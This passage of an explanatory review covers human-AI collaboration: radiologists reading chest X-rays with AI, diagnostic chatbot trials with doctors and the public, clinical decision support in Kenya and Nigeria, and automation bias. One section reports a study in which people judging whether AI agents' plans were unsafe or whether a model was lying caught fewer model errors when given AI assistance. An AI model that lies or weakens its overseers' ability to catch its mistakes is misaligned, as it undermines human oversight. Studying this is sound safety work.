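The share of cases that should go to a radiologist depends on the cost of missing a condition. The researchers assumed that a radiologist's time costs $10 per case and the AI's costs nothing. For cloudy patches in the lungs, the AI should decide almost everything if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If the cost is very high, radiologists should be involved in about 51% of cases, in most of those without seeing the AI's prediction. Compared with having radiologists read everything unaided, the most accurate policy would make fewer costly mistakes and save $4.90 of radiologists' time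 per case.

By this calculation, dividing the cases achieves synergy, while giving everyone the AI's predictions doesn't even achieve augmentation. But this conclusion depends on the radiologists' mistakes in combining the evidence. Without those mistakes, the best policy would send many more cases to assisted radiologists.

The policy is also a calculation from readings in which no hospital had actually divided the cases. It handles one condition at a time, although a patient may have several. Radiologists who knew that the AI had already removed the easy cases might read the rest differently. (Trials in cancer screening have put similar divisions into practice and come later.)

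In a 2025 editorial, Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the experiment's authors, and the cardiologist Eric Topol argued more broadly for giving AI and radiologists separate roles. One arrangement they proposed would give some images to the AI, some to radiologists and the rest to both, according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*. Rajpurkar thought the larger change would come when AI systems could handle the range of tasks of a senior medical resident. He said in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* that they could not yet do so.

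### Some radiologists gain and others lose

A hospital might instead show the AI's predictions only to the radiologists who benefit from them. In the experiment, 48% of radiologists improved with the AI. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) looked for ways to identify these radiologists in advance. They studied 140 of the radiologists and all 15 findings for which the AI made predictions.

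The AI's effect on radiologists' error, measured on a scale of 0 to 100, ranged from an increase of 1.3 points to a reduction of 1.4 points. Without the AI, their errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points, so it could noticeably change where a radiologist ranked among colleagues. The effect varied much more for the overall judgement of whether an X-ray was abnormal, from an increase in error of 8.9 points to a reduction of 5.6 points.

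Years of experience, a specialty in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools did not predict which radiologists would benefit from the AI. Weaker radiologists did not reliably gain more either. Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of patients and the AI's effect on another, because a radiologist who happens to read badly without the AI will look weak and will then probably read better with it, even if the AI doesn't help. Weaker radiologists appeared to gain much more when the same patients were used for both measurements, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when the patients were separate.

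The accuracy of the AI's prediction mattered more. When it was within 20 points of the specialists' average, seeing it reduced radiologists' error by 0.7 points. When it was more than 80 points off, seeing it increased their error by 16.8 points. Such large errors were rare (371 readings, compared with more than 176,000 in the accurate group), but the radiologists evidently did not always recognise them. Overestimates by the AI also did more harm than underestimates of the same size.

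Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed all 227 radiologists and found that accuracy and calibration partly predicted who gained from the AI. Calibration here means how closely a radiologist's average confidence matches how often they are right. Among equally well-calibrated radiologists, the less accurate gained more. Better calibration was also associated with larger gains when accuracy was equal, by about half a percentage point for each standard deviation of calibration. A plausible reason is that radiologists who know how often they are wrong can better judge when to follow the AI. The associations were not statistically significant in a subset of 140 radiologists meant to match the earlier analysis, so a hospital could not yet rely on them to choose who should see the predictions.

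Martin also found a small average gain, from 90.1% of judgements correct to 90.6%. He counted only whether a radiologist's probability estimate was on the right side of 50%, and he included all 15 findings. Most of the findings are rare, so someone who answered "absent" every time would also score above 90%.

### An unfamiliar tool in an artificial setting

Radiologists in the experiment could not harm a patient by making a mistake, and they gave their answers on sliders instead of writing a report. They also had no earlier X-rays for comparison, which are often available in practice. Still, they agreed with the specialists about as often as the Stanford radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays. Offering some of them a $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference, so a lack of effort probably doesn't explain the results.

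A stronger objection is that the radiologists barely knew the tool. Fifty examples may be too few to learn when an AI is reliable, and the experiment could not measure the effect of months of use. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an approved AI tool for detecting blood clots in the lungs. Across more than 100,000 scans, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year.

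Radiologists' use of an AI can therefore change a lot with experience. But a fall in overrides doesn't show that the remaining ones are better, and patients' death rates did not change. Some radiologists still rejected half of the clots the AI flagged, while others accepted nearly all. When radiologists diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged, radiologists and the AI agreed that 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days showed no clot. Some of the original diagnoses may have been wrong, but treatment may also have cleared some real clots.

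### Newer tools

CheXpert dates from 2019 and gave only probabilities, without marking the suspicious area on the image. A better AI would mislead radiologists less often, but underreliance on it would do more harm because each rejected prediction would be more likely to have been right.

Some newer tools have clearly improved accuracy. *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* (2025) tested 18 readers looking for collapsed lungs on 125 X-rays, first without and then with an AI that scored 0.965 on the ranking measure. All six groups improved, from experienced radiologists to junior radiographers, and the less experienced readers gained most. The researchers grouped readers by training rather than by their scores, so the larger gains among juniors cannot be explained by selecting people who had scored badly by chance the first time. This is good evidence of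 augmentation for one well-defined condition.

How a tool presents its output may also matter. EMJ's *AI Tools Can Improve Accuracy in Chest Radiograph Reporting* describes a 2026 study in which an AI filled in a structured report on bedside X-rays for the radiologist to check, and accuracy improved. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* describes another 2026 study, by Lemke and colleagues, in which radiologists worked faster with AI but were no more accurate.

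Underreliance has persisted with some newer tools. *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* (2025) tested three radiologists on abdominal X-rays of children, some of whom had a dangerous folding of the bowel. The AI alone caught 81.7% of these cases, while the radiologists caught 49.7% without it and 47.6% with it. The share of healthy children they correctly cleared rose from 77.1% to 93.0% with the AI, above the AI's own 81.7%, though one radiologist accounted for much of the gain. If both kinds of accuracy count equally, the radiologists averaged 63% alone and 70% with the AI, which is augmentation but not synergy because the AI alone reached 82%.

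Other new tools write a draft report for the radiologist to edit, and their main benefit so far is speed. Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports* describes a study in which drafts cut five radiologists' average reading time from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds, and the radiologists also became better at detecting some conditions. HealthDay's *Generative AI model for draft radiological reporting improves documentation efficiency* covers a test of a drafting tool in live practice at Northwestern University. Radiologists took 159.8 seconds per case with the tool and 189.2 without, and reviewers who checked 800 cases found no difference in accuracy. A hospital may well want such a tool for the time it saves, even if the diagnoses are no better.

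Drafts also make it easy to agree with the machine. Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* covers another study of five radiologists, who approved a considerably larger share of drafts without changes as the study went on. The researchers suggested that this reflected growing confidence in the AI. The radiologists may have learned that the drafts were usually right, or they may have begun to check them less carefully. Researchers could find out which by slipping in drafts with known errors and counting how many the radiologists correct.

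## Doctors and patients who use chatbots for diagnosis

The radiologists in the X-ray experiment saw the AI's predictions without asking for them, but a chatbot user has to decide what to type and which parts of a long reply to believe. One of the first randomised trials of chatbots in diagnosis took place in late 2023, when the paid version of ChatGPT ran on OpenAI's language model GPT-4.

### Fifty doctors and six written cases

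Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 US doctors an hour to solve up to six written cases. All of them could use their usual resources, such as Google or the medical reference site UpToDate, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4. None were trained to use GPT-4, and eight had never used a chatbot like it.

The cases gave the history, examination and laboratory results of real patients. Nobody had released these cases publicly, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training. The researchers left out very simple and extremely rare cases, and reworded phrases that would give the diagnosis away. For example, "livedo reticularis" became a purple, red, lacy rash.

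For each case, the doctors named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Two graders scored every answer without knowing which group it came from. Most points were for the possible diagnoses and the evidence, so a doctor could reach the right diagnosis and still score badly.

Doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment, the difference was 2 percentage points, with a margin of error from −4 to 8, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a moderate one. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases, 16 points better than the doctors without it, although this estimate is rough because it comes from only three runs through the six cases. The trial therefore found no clear augmentation and no synergy.

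Goh and colleagues thought that prompting might explain the gap. They had refined their own prompt over several rounds and gave GPT-4 each case together with the questions, while the doctors wrote their own prompts. Doctors might also have seen a correct suggestion and dismissed it because it contradicted their first impression. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, notes that the trial tested none of these explanations. The scoring may also have helped GPT-4, because blank answers received no points. A language model can easily fill in every box, while a doctor with several more cases to finish may write less.

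Goh's group then ran a second trial, in which 92 doctors decided how to manage patients in five written cases. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, another 2026 review, reports that doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it, which counts as augmentation, and took about two minutes longer per case. According to the review, the contrast between the two trials does not show that chatbots are generally better at management than at diagnosis, because the trials differed in their tasks and scoring.

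### Members of the public with a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested people who, unlike doctors, mostly do not know which symptoms matter. The Oxford-led team recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked them to imagine having the symptoms in one of ten scenarios, such as a 20-year-old student suddenly getting a severe headache on a night out. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered.

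Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each. Four other doctors drew up lists of relevant conditions. Participants were randomly assigned so that three-quarters of the responses came from people using one of three language models, and the rest came from a control group who could use anything they would normally use at home. Most of the control group relied on an internet search or their own knowledge.

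Models given the full scenarios named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. The table shows how much this rate fell when a person was involved.

| At least one relevant condition appeared in | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer to the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model's conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
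| The participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

The first loss, of 18 to 32 points, happened during the conversation. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16, the person's first message left out information the model needed. In seven of those 16, the person mentioned more symptoms later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's replies could be.

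The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

The second loss, of more than 30 points, came between the conversation and the final answer. The models' replies included an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were relevant. Participants then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they picked out the good suggestions only slightly better than chance.

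The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as those of people with a chatbot. Both groups chose the right course of action in roughly 43% of cases, while the models alone did so in 56.3%. The study tested for both augmentation and synergy and found neither.

The participants were not ill and earned £2.25 for taking part. A person with a real headache can notice new symptoms and has a much stronger reason to keep asking questions. The conditions participants listed may also matter less than what they decided to do, and the chatbots made no clear difference to those decisions.

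### Giving the model a fixed role

If bad prompts were the problem in the first Goh trial, a prepared prompt should help. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 70 doctors, using the same six cases and 19-point scale. Its version of GPT-4 had standing instructions to analyse the case, set out where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor, and criticise both sets of diagnoses. The doctor only had to paste in the text of the case.

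In one group, doctors saw the AI's opinion before giving their own. In the other, they answered first with the help of ordinary resources, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI and could revise their answers after seeing its opinion. The first answers averaged 75%, which the researchers used as the score for doctors without AI. Doctors scored 82% after a second opinion from the AI and 85% when the AI went first. The AI alone scored 87%.

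So this arrangement achieved augmentation but not synergy. The AI alone had done about as well in the first Goh trial, which suggests the gain came from the new arrangement, not from a better model. But more of these doctors had used chatbots before, which may also have helped.

Doctors who revise an answer might improve it just by looking at the case twice. That cannot explain the result for the group that saw the AI's opinion first. The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which carry four of the 19 points, the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher. In the other group, the AI's second opinion raised the score for these decisions in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

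The AI's second opinion was also less independent than it looked. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 3% of the time when the AI went first, but 48% of the time when it had already seen the doctor's answers, even though it had been told to disregard them. A doctor who takes such agreement as confirmation makes the same mistake as the radiologists who counted one shadow twice.

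In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave doctors ready-made suggestions from GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, on difficult kidney cases, so the doctors didn't have to write prompts. The 97 participants were mostly kidney specialists in France. Doctors included the right diagnosis in their top three in 37.2% of cases without AI and 57.5% with the suggestions. GPT-5 alone did so in 77.1%. Part of the doctors' gain may have arisen because the control group, unlike Goh's, had no other resources to consult.

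The doctors did not write any prompts, so poor prompting cannot explain the remaining gap of 20 points. In this trial, doctors made far more errors by not adopting GPT-5's correct suggestions than by accepting its incorrect ones. In 178 cases, the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, but the doctor corrected the answer in only 85. Only one of 69 correct first answers became wrong after the doctor saw an incorrect suggestion.

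Doctors who knew a suggestion was coming were right in 25.4% of their first answers, compared with 37.2% in the control group. They may have tried less hard on an answer they could change. Comparing their answers before and after the suggestion gives a gain of 32 percentage points, but the randomised comparison with the control group gives 20, which is the safer estimate. Less effort on first answers could also have exaggerated the benefit of second opinions in Everett's trial, although the first answers there were about as good as those of Goh's control group.

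### Doctors with training

Goh and colleagues' other suggested remedy was training. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 58 doctors in Pakistan. According to LUMS, the Pakistani university where Qazi works, all of them first completed 20 hours of training, which included how to recognise the AI's mistakes. The random half who could then use GPT-4o scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it.

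This is a very large augmentation effect, again without synergy. It is weaker evidence for the training, because both groups had completed it. Measuring the training's effect would have required another group who used GPT-4o without being trained. The doctors without AI also scored far lower than those in the American trials, which left more room for improvement.

The table compares the trials that measured all three arrangements. The last row shows how often the right diagnosis was among the top three, and the other rows show scores on diagnostic reasoning scales.

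| Trial | Doctors alone | Doctors with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, GPT-4 without training | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| US, GPT-4 giving a second opinion | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| US, GPT-4 giving the first opinion | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Pakistan, GPT-4o after training | 43% | 71% | About 83% |
| Mostly France, fixed suggestions from GPT-5 | 37% | 58% | 77% |

A further trial tested augmentation by comparing 249 doctors in Indonesia, Kenya and the Netherlands with and without GPT-4o. *Impact of LLM Assistance on Physician Decision-Making* reports that access to the model improved their performance on written cases.

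### Real patients in Kenya and Nigeria

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer with a three-year diploma instead of a doctor. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to read the officer's notes during the visit and offers advice automatically. It shows a red alert when the notes appear to contain a harmful or incorrect decision.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom and colleagues, 2025), an early study of about 40,000 visits, found that clinicians who had the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Doctors identified these errors from the written records. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then measured patient outcomes. The trial randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without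 the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients.

Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that the tool prevented about five failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures to one more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely. Failures were rare in both groups, so there were few to prevent. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations by Sam Waton and Jishnu Das indicating that detecting a modest effect on rare events, such as deaths and hospital stays, would require far more patients, for example over 100,000.

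The tool did improve the records. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to approve the diagnosis and the treatment plan when the officer had used it. It cost about four US cents per patient, less than the 15 cents it seems to have saved on antibiotics.

Officers did not always act on its warnings. A panel examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought the officers' response was unjustified in 72% of cases, so underreliance may be one reason patients did not clearly benefit. The trial had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it could test only augmentation.

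Records can improve without care improving. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, examined this directly at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker saw each patient, wrote a care plan, received feedback from a language model and revised the plan. A doctor then saw the same patient independently and treated them. Later, the doctor compared the worker's two plans without knowing which one had been revised.

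The workers liked the feedback and changed their diagnosis for 41% of patients and their prescriptions for 54%. University doctors who read the notes afterwards preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests showed that the feedback led workers to drop unnecessary malaria tests but also to add unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections, and that they did not detect significantly more of these illnesses.

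The model made 3.75 recommendations per patient. On tests and prescriptions, these were about as likely to move the worker's plan away from the doctor's as towards it. Workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at choosing those that brought the two plans closer together.

This trial also tested augmentation, but found it only in the judgements of people who relied on the notes. A model can make a plan fit the notes better even when the notes omit something important, and a reviewer who has only the notes cannot detect the omission. The reviewers in Kenya also had only the notes, which makes the fall in errors there less convincing. The Nigerian result is also limited, because the doctors' plans were not always right and the workers said they would normally have referred 77% of these patients to a doctor.

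### What written cases leave out

In a written case, someone has already questioned and examined the patient, ordered the first tests and chosen which facts to include. The 92% that GPT-4 scored "alone" therefore depended on the work of the clinicians who prepared the cases. Goh and colleagues warned against using their result to justify diagnosis without a doctor.

This affects what synergy means in a clinic. The Oxford study showed that a chatbot performs worse when it gets its facts from a patient's own account than from a doctor's summary. A clinician using the chatbot could therefore outperform the chatbot alone, even if the clinician contributed only a good examination. None of the trials with real patients tested this, because none measured the AI alone.

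Missing facts were only part of the problem in Nigeria. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the symptoms the doctor had recorded, its feedback improved, but this closed only a small part of the gap between the workers' plans and the doctors' plans.

A model can also help a clinician find a missing fact. Michigan Public (2026) describes a visit in which AI Consult led Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, to listen to an infant's heart. She heard a whoosh, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. The model could not have heard the murmur itself, but Njeri says she would have missed it without the model. "That child would have just gone home," she said. One story cannot show how often this happens, but a test based on a written case cannot measure this benefit if the case already mentions the murmur.

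Models may also be weaker at the start of a case, when there is less evidence. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a study by Arya Rao and colleagues in which leading models identified the final diagnosis accurately but were worse at listing the possibilities a doctor should consider first.

Written cases also end at the diagnosis. A real patient still has to get the medicine, take it and come back if it does not work. The benefit of a better diagnosis can be lost at any of these steps, and many patients recover even after a poor diagnosis.

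### Stronger models

Most of these trials used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which are far behind the best models of late 2026, so the trials' exact scores are out of date, especially those for the model alone. *“Thinking” AI Outperforms Human Doctors on Real-Life Data* covers a study that Peter Brodeur and colleagues published in *Science* in April 2026, in which a newer model that reasons at length before answering beat doctors on its own.

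Doctors' difficulty in using a model's advice may last longer. Specialists using GPT-5, a newer model, still failed to correct more than half of the mistakes it could have helped them fix. A stronger model would give more correct suggestions, so assisted doctors would probably improve, but so would the model alone. Whether the gap between the two narrows depends on how many of the extra correct suggestions doctors accept.

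For the public, a newer model might recover some of what was lost in conversation by asking about symptoms that people forget to mention, but people might still forget the right suggestion or not act on it. Bean and colleagues thought it unclear whether better models would help real users or only widen the gap between the model's ability and the users'.

Developers cannot easily settle this by having another model play the patient. When the Oxford team tried it, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. Their success in a scenario also did not predict how well people would name conditions in the same scenario.

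## Automation bias: what people do when the machine is wrong

Doctors in the kidney trial almost never gave up a correct answer because of a wrong suggestion from GPT-5. In other experiments, people followed most of the wrong advice a machine gave them.

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of mistake. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a radiologist overlooks a tumour that the software left unmarked. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice from the machine without checking it, or despite evidence against it, as when a radiologist orders a biopsy because the software marked harmless tissue.

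### A flight simulator with an imperfect aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, measured both kinds of error in a simulated flight task. The figures below come from Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*.

Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target and pressed buttons when their aircraft passed certain points on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. These students knew that the aid was sometimes wrong and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

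There were 100 events to respond to. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

| Type of event | Correct responses without the aid | Correct responses with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid right (88 events) | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| Aid silent (6 events) | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| Aid wrong (6 events) | About 6 | 2.1 |
| All 100 events | 83.7 | 88.7 |

Students with an automated aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen.

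The published abstract emphasises that students without the aid did better, which is true when the aid failed. Over all 100 events, students with the aid did better, so this classic experiment on automation bias also found augmentation. It did not find clear synergy, because the aid alone was right 88 times out of 100 and students using it averaged 88.7.

Excessive trust does not fully explain the errors. On average, the students thought the aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, yet they still did not watch the gauges closely enough. Students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds.

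### When a fallible aid still helps

Whether an aid improves decisions overall depends on how often it is right and on how people respond in each case. Let p be the share of cases in which the machine is right. Let g be the gain in people's accuracy on those cases when they have the machine's output, and h the harm to their accuracy on the cases in which it is wrong. Then:

change in accuracy = p × g − (1 − p) × h

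The output improves accuracy only if p is greater than h / (g + h).

In the flight experiment, g was about 13 percentage points and h about 52, so the aid had to be right in at least 80% of events to be worth having. It was right in 88%. If it had failed on more than a fifth of events, students who behaved in the same way would have done better without it. (In practice they would probably have watched the gauges more closely.)

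An experiment can therefore find a very large h even when the machine is useful overall. An experiment in which the machine is always wrong measures only h.

### Mammograms with false ratings

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested whether experience protects radiologists from automation bias. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard set of categories that runs from normal to proven cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

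| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

The same radiologists also relied too little on correct suggestions, choosing another category about one time in five. If the rates in the table apply to all 40 test mammograms, the inexperienced radiologists rated about 62% correctly and the very experienced ones about 71%. Copying every suggestion would have given 70%.

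All the radiologists saw suggestions throughout, so the results do not show how many of the 12 mammograms they would have rated correctly on their own. *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying the figures to practice, because the system was simulated. Users would probably soon stop trusting a real tool that suggested the wrong category in 30% of cases.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller experiment that did include unaided readings. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in a blood vessel, on 20 brain scans, with and without AI. On some scans, the AI had marked an aneurysm that was not there. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable 63% of the time without the AI, but only 23% of the time with it. The rate for moderately experienced readers fell from 60% to 47%, and for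 very experienced readers it was 63% both times. Nine readers are too few to show that experts are immune, but both studies found that the least experienced readers were the most easily misled.

### A film quiz that the AI failed

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still admit to not knowing an answer when an AI answer is available. In five experiments with 3,132 participants in total, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could always say that they did not know. The researchers chose details that online texts rarely mention so that the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, would answer incorrectly, which it nearly always did.

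The table shows the results when participants had no money at stake. In the first four experiments, participants could choose whether to ask the AI. In the fifth, its answer appeared automatically.

| Experiment | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
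| 3 | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 4 | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |

In the last three experiments combined, participants answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. Some participants must have given up answers that they would otherwise have got right, because merely replacing "I don't know" with wrong answers would have left the number of correct answers unchanged. Participants were also much more confident with AI, averaging 76 on a scale of 0 to 100 in experiment 2, compared with 30 without it. Capraro told IBM that this looked like "outsourcing the judgment altogether".

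Paying for accuracy helped a little. In some groups, participants earned ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". In experiment 3, this incentive reduced the average number of questions on which participants with AI consulted it from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six. It raised their correct answers from 11% to 16% and their "I don't know" answers from 2% to 8%. Participants with the same incentive and no AI said "I don't know" 41% of the time. At these rates, participants would lose an average of about 36 cents each with AI and three cents without it.

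The researchers selected questions that the AI would get wrong, so the fall from 27.5% to 9.2% doesn't show how chatbots affect people's accuracy in general. In the formula above, p was close to zero, so the experiments measured only the harm. If an AI is right on 90% of everyday questions and raises people's accuracy on those by 20 points, it will improve their accuracy overall even if it does as much harm on the other 10% as these experiments found. The researchers also tested GPT-5.5 and two other leading models on the questions. All three failed on one question but were often right on the others, so participants might have gained from using them.

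The results on these selected questions do show that people often fail to notice when an AI's answer is wrong, even on a subject they know something about. Marcoccia and colleagues also argue that following the advice cannot have been sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants did not know how the researchers had chosen the questions, and someone whose chatbot is usually right has some reason to trust it on these questions too. The payment rule also made it worth answering whenever an answer seemed more likely to be right than wrong. So once participants mistakenly thought the AI was probably right, it made sense for them to stop saying "I don't know". Nobody has yet tested whether people do this as readily when the AI is usually correct, in which case it would often be an improvement.

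People may also be more careful outside an experiment. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States, and many said they checked AI output, for example by comparing it with other online sources. Such self-reports are weak evidence about what people do in a particular case. The students in the flight simulator often did not check a gauge, even though a glance would have been enough.

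### People who judge the same questions as an AI

AI developers rely on people to catch harmful or false output, and they increasingly give those people AI tools to help. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested two such tools. Sampura Research led the study, with co-authors from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities, including Stanford. The 416 participants judged 3,957 items, deciding, for example, whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying. At least three people judged each item under each condition, and their most common answer counted as the group's answer.

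One tool used Anthropic's model Sonnet to offer three possible answers, with a short reason for each. The other used Google's Gemini to split the question into smaller ones, answer those it was confident about and leave the rest to the person. The researchers also had each model answer the questions alone, which showed where it went wrong.

| Tool | Group accuracy on all items | Group accuracy where the model was wrong | Change where the model was right |
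|---|---|---|---|
| Three possible answers (Sonnet) | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | +7.3 points |
| Smaller questions (Gemini) | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | +11.5 points |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people caught far fewer of the model's errors. For every 1,000 items, the groups who saw Sonnet's suggestions gave about 56 fewer correct answers where the model was wrong and about 48 more where it was right. By the formula above, Sonnet's suggestions had to be right on more than about 69% of the items to raise accuracy, and they were right on 65%. For Gemini, the threshold was only about 56% and its suggestions were right on about 63%, so accuracy rose slightly.

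On one set of tasks, unaided groups recognised 89.7% of unsafe plans. With the tools, groups recognised 81.2% and 84.9%, although they were better at recognising safe plans. This trade-off may be bad for safety work even when overall accuracy improves, because the person is there to catch the AI's mistakes.

When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, people chose the right one only 11% of the time on questions about lying and 16% on questions about values. The tool showed the answers in random order and hid the model's confidence, so people could not use either to tell which answer Sonnet preferred. The preferred answer may have come with a more convincing reason, or people may have found the same wrong answer plausible on their own.

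Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the result. They also classified each item by the answer the model gave on its own, which was not always the advice people saw. The effects varied widely between sets of questions. Both tools raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about bias and fairness, while Sonnet's suggestions lowered it by 26 points on one set of factual questions, perhaps partly because that tool could not search the web.

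### Algorithm aversion

*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, warns of both automation bias and its opposite, "algorithmic aversion", in which people reject information because it comes from an algorithm. The idea is best known from experiments that Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published in 2015. People who had watched an algorithm make forecasting errors became less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster.

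Underreliance has causes other than aversion. For example, the radiologists who gave CheXpert's predictions too little weight may have been more confident in their own reading. People also tend to underweight advice from other people. Marcoccia and colleagues cite research in which people typically moved about a third of the way towards an adviser's answer, when moving halfway would have been more accurate.

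Whether people rely on a machine too little or too much seems to depend on several things, including what they have seen it do. Dietvorst's participants had just watched an algorithm make mistakes, while Dratsch's radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row.

Whether people follow a machine's mistakes may also depend on whether they have a firm opinion of their own. Specialists reading difficult kidney cases had reasons for their first answers and rarely dropped correct ones. Participants in the film quiz had little basis for their own answers and mostly accepted the AI's. This would also explain why inexperienced readers followed false findings on scans more often than experts did.

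People may also do whatever takes less work. In the flight simulator, they relied on the aid, which meant less watching. For the clinical officers in Kenya, accepting a red alert usually meant going back and changing a decision, and they often left it as it was. This explanation is tentative, because the studies differ in many other ways.

The design of an experiment also affects which error researchers find. If they plant many false suggestions, participants have many chances to show automation bias and few to show underreliance. If the machine is nearly always right, the reverse is true. The mammogram experiment is unusual in clearly showing both errors. Its results for right and wrong suggestions need to be read together, because a hospital that only encouraged its radiologists to trust the AI more, or only to trust it less, would reduce one error and probably increase the other.

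### Tests of the usual remedies

The Partnership on AI hoped that explanations, measures of uncertainty and training would protect judges from automation bias. Experiments have tested all three, along with several other remedies.

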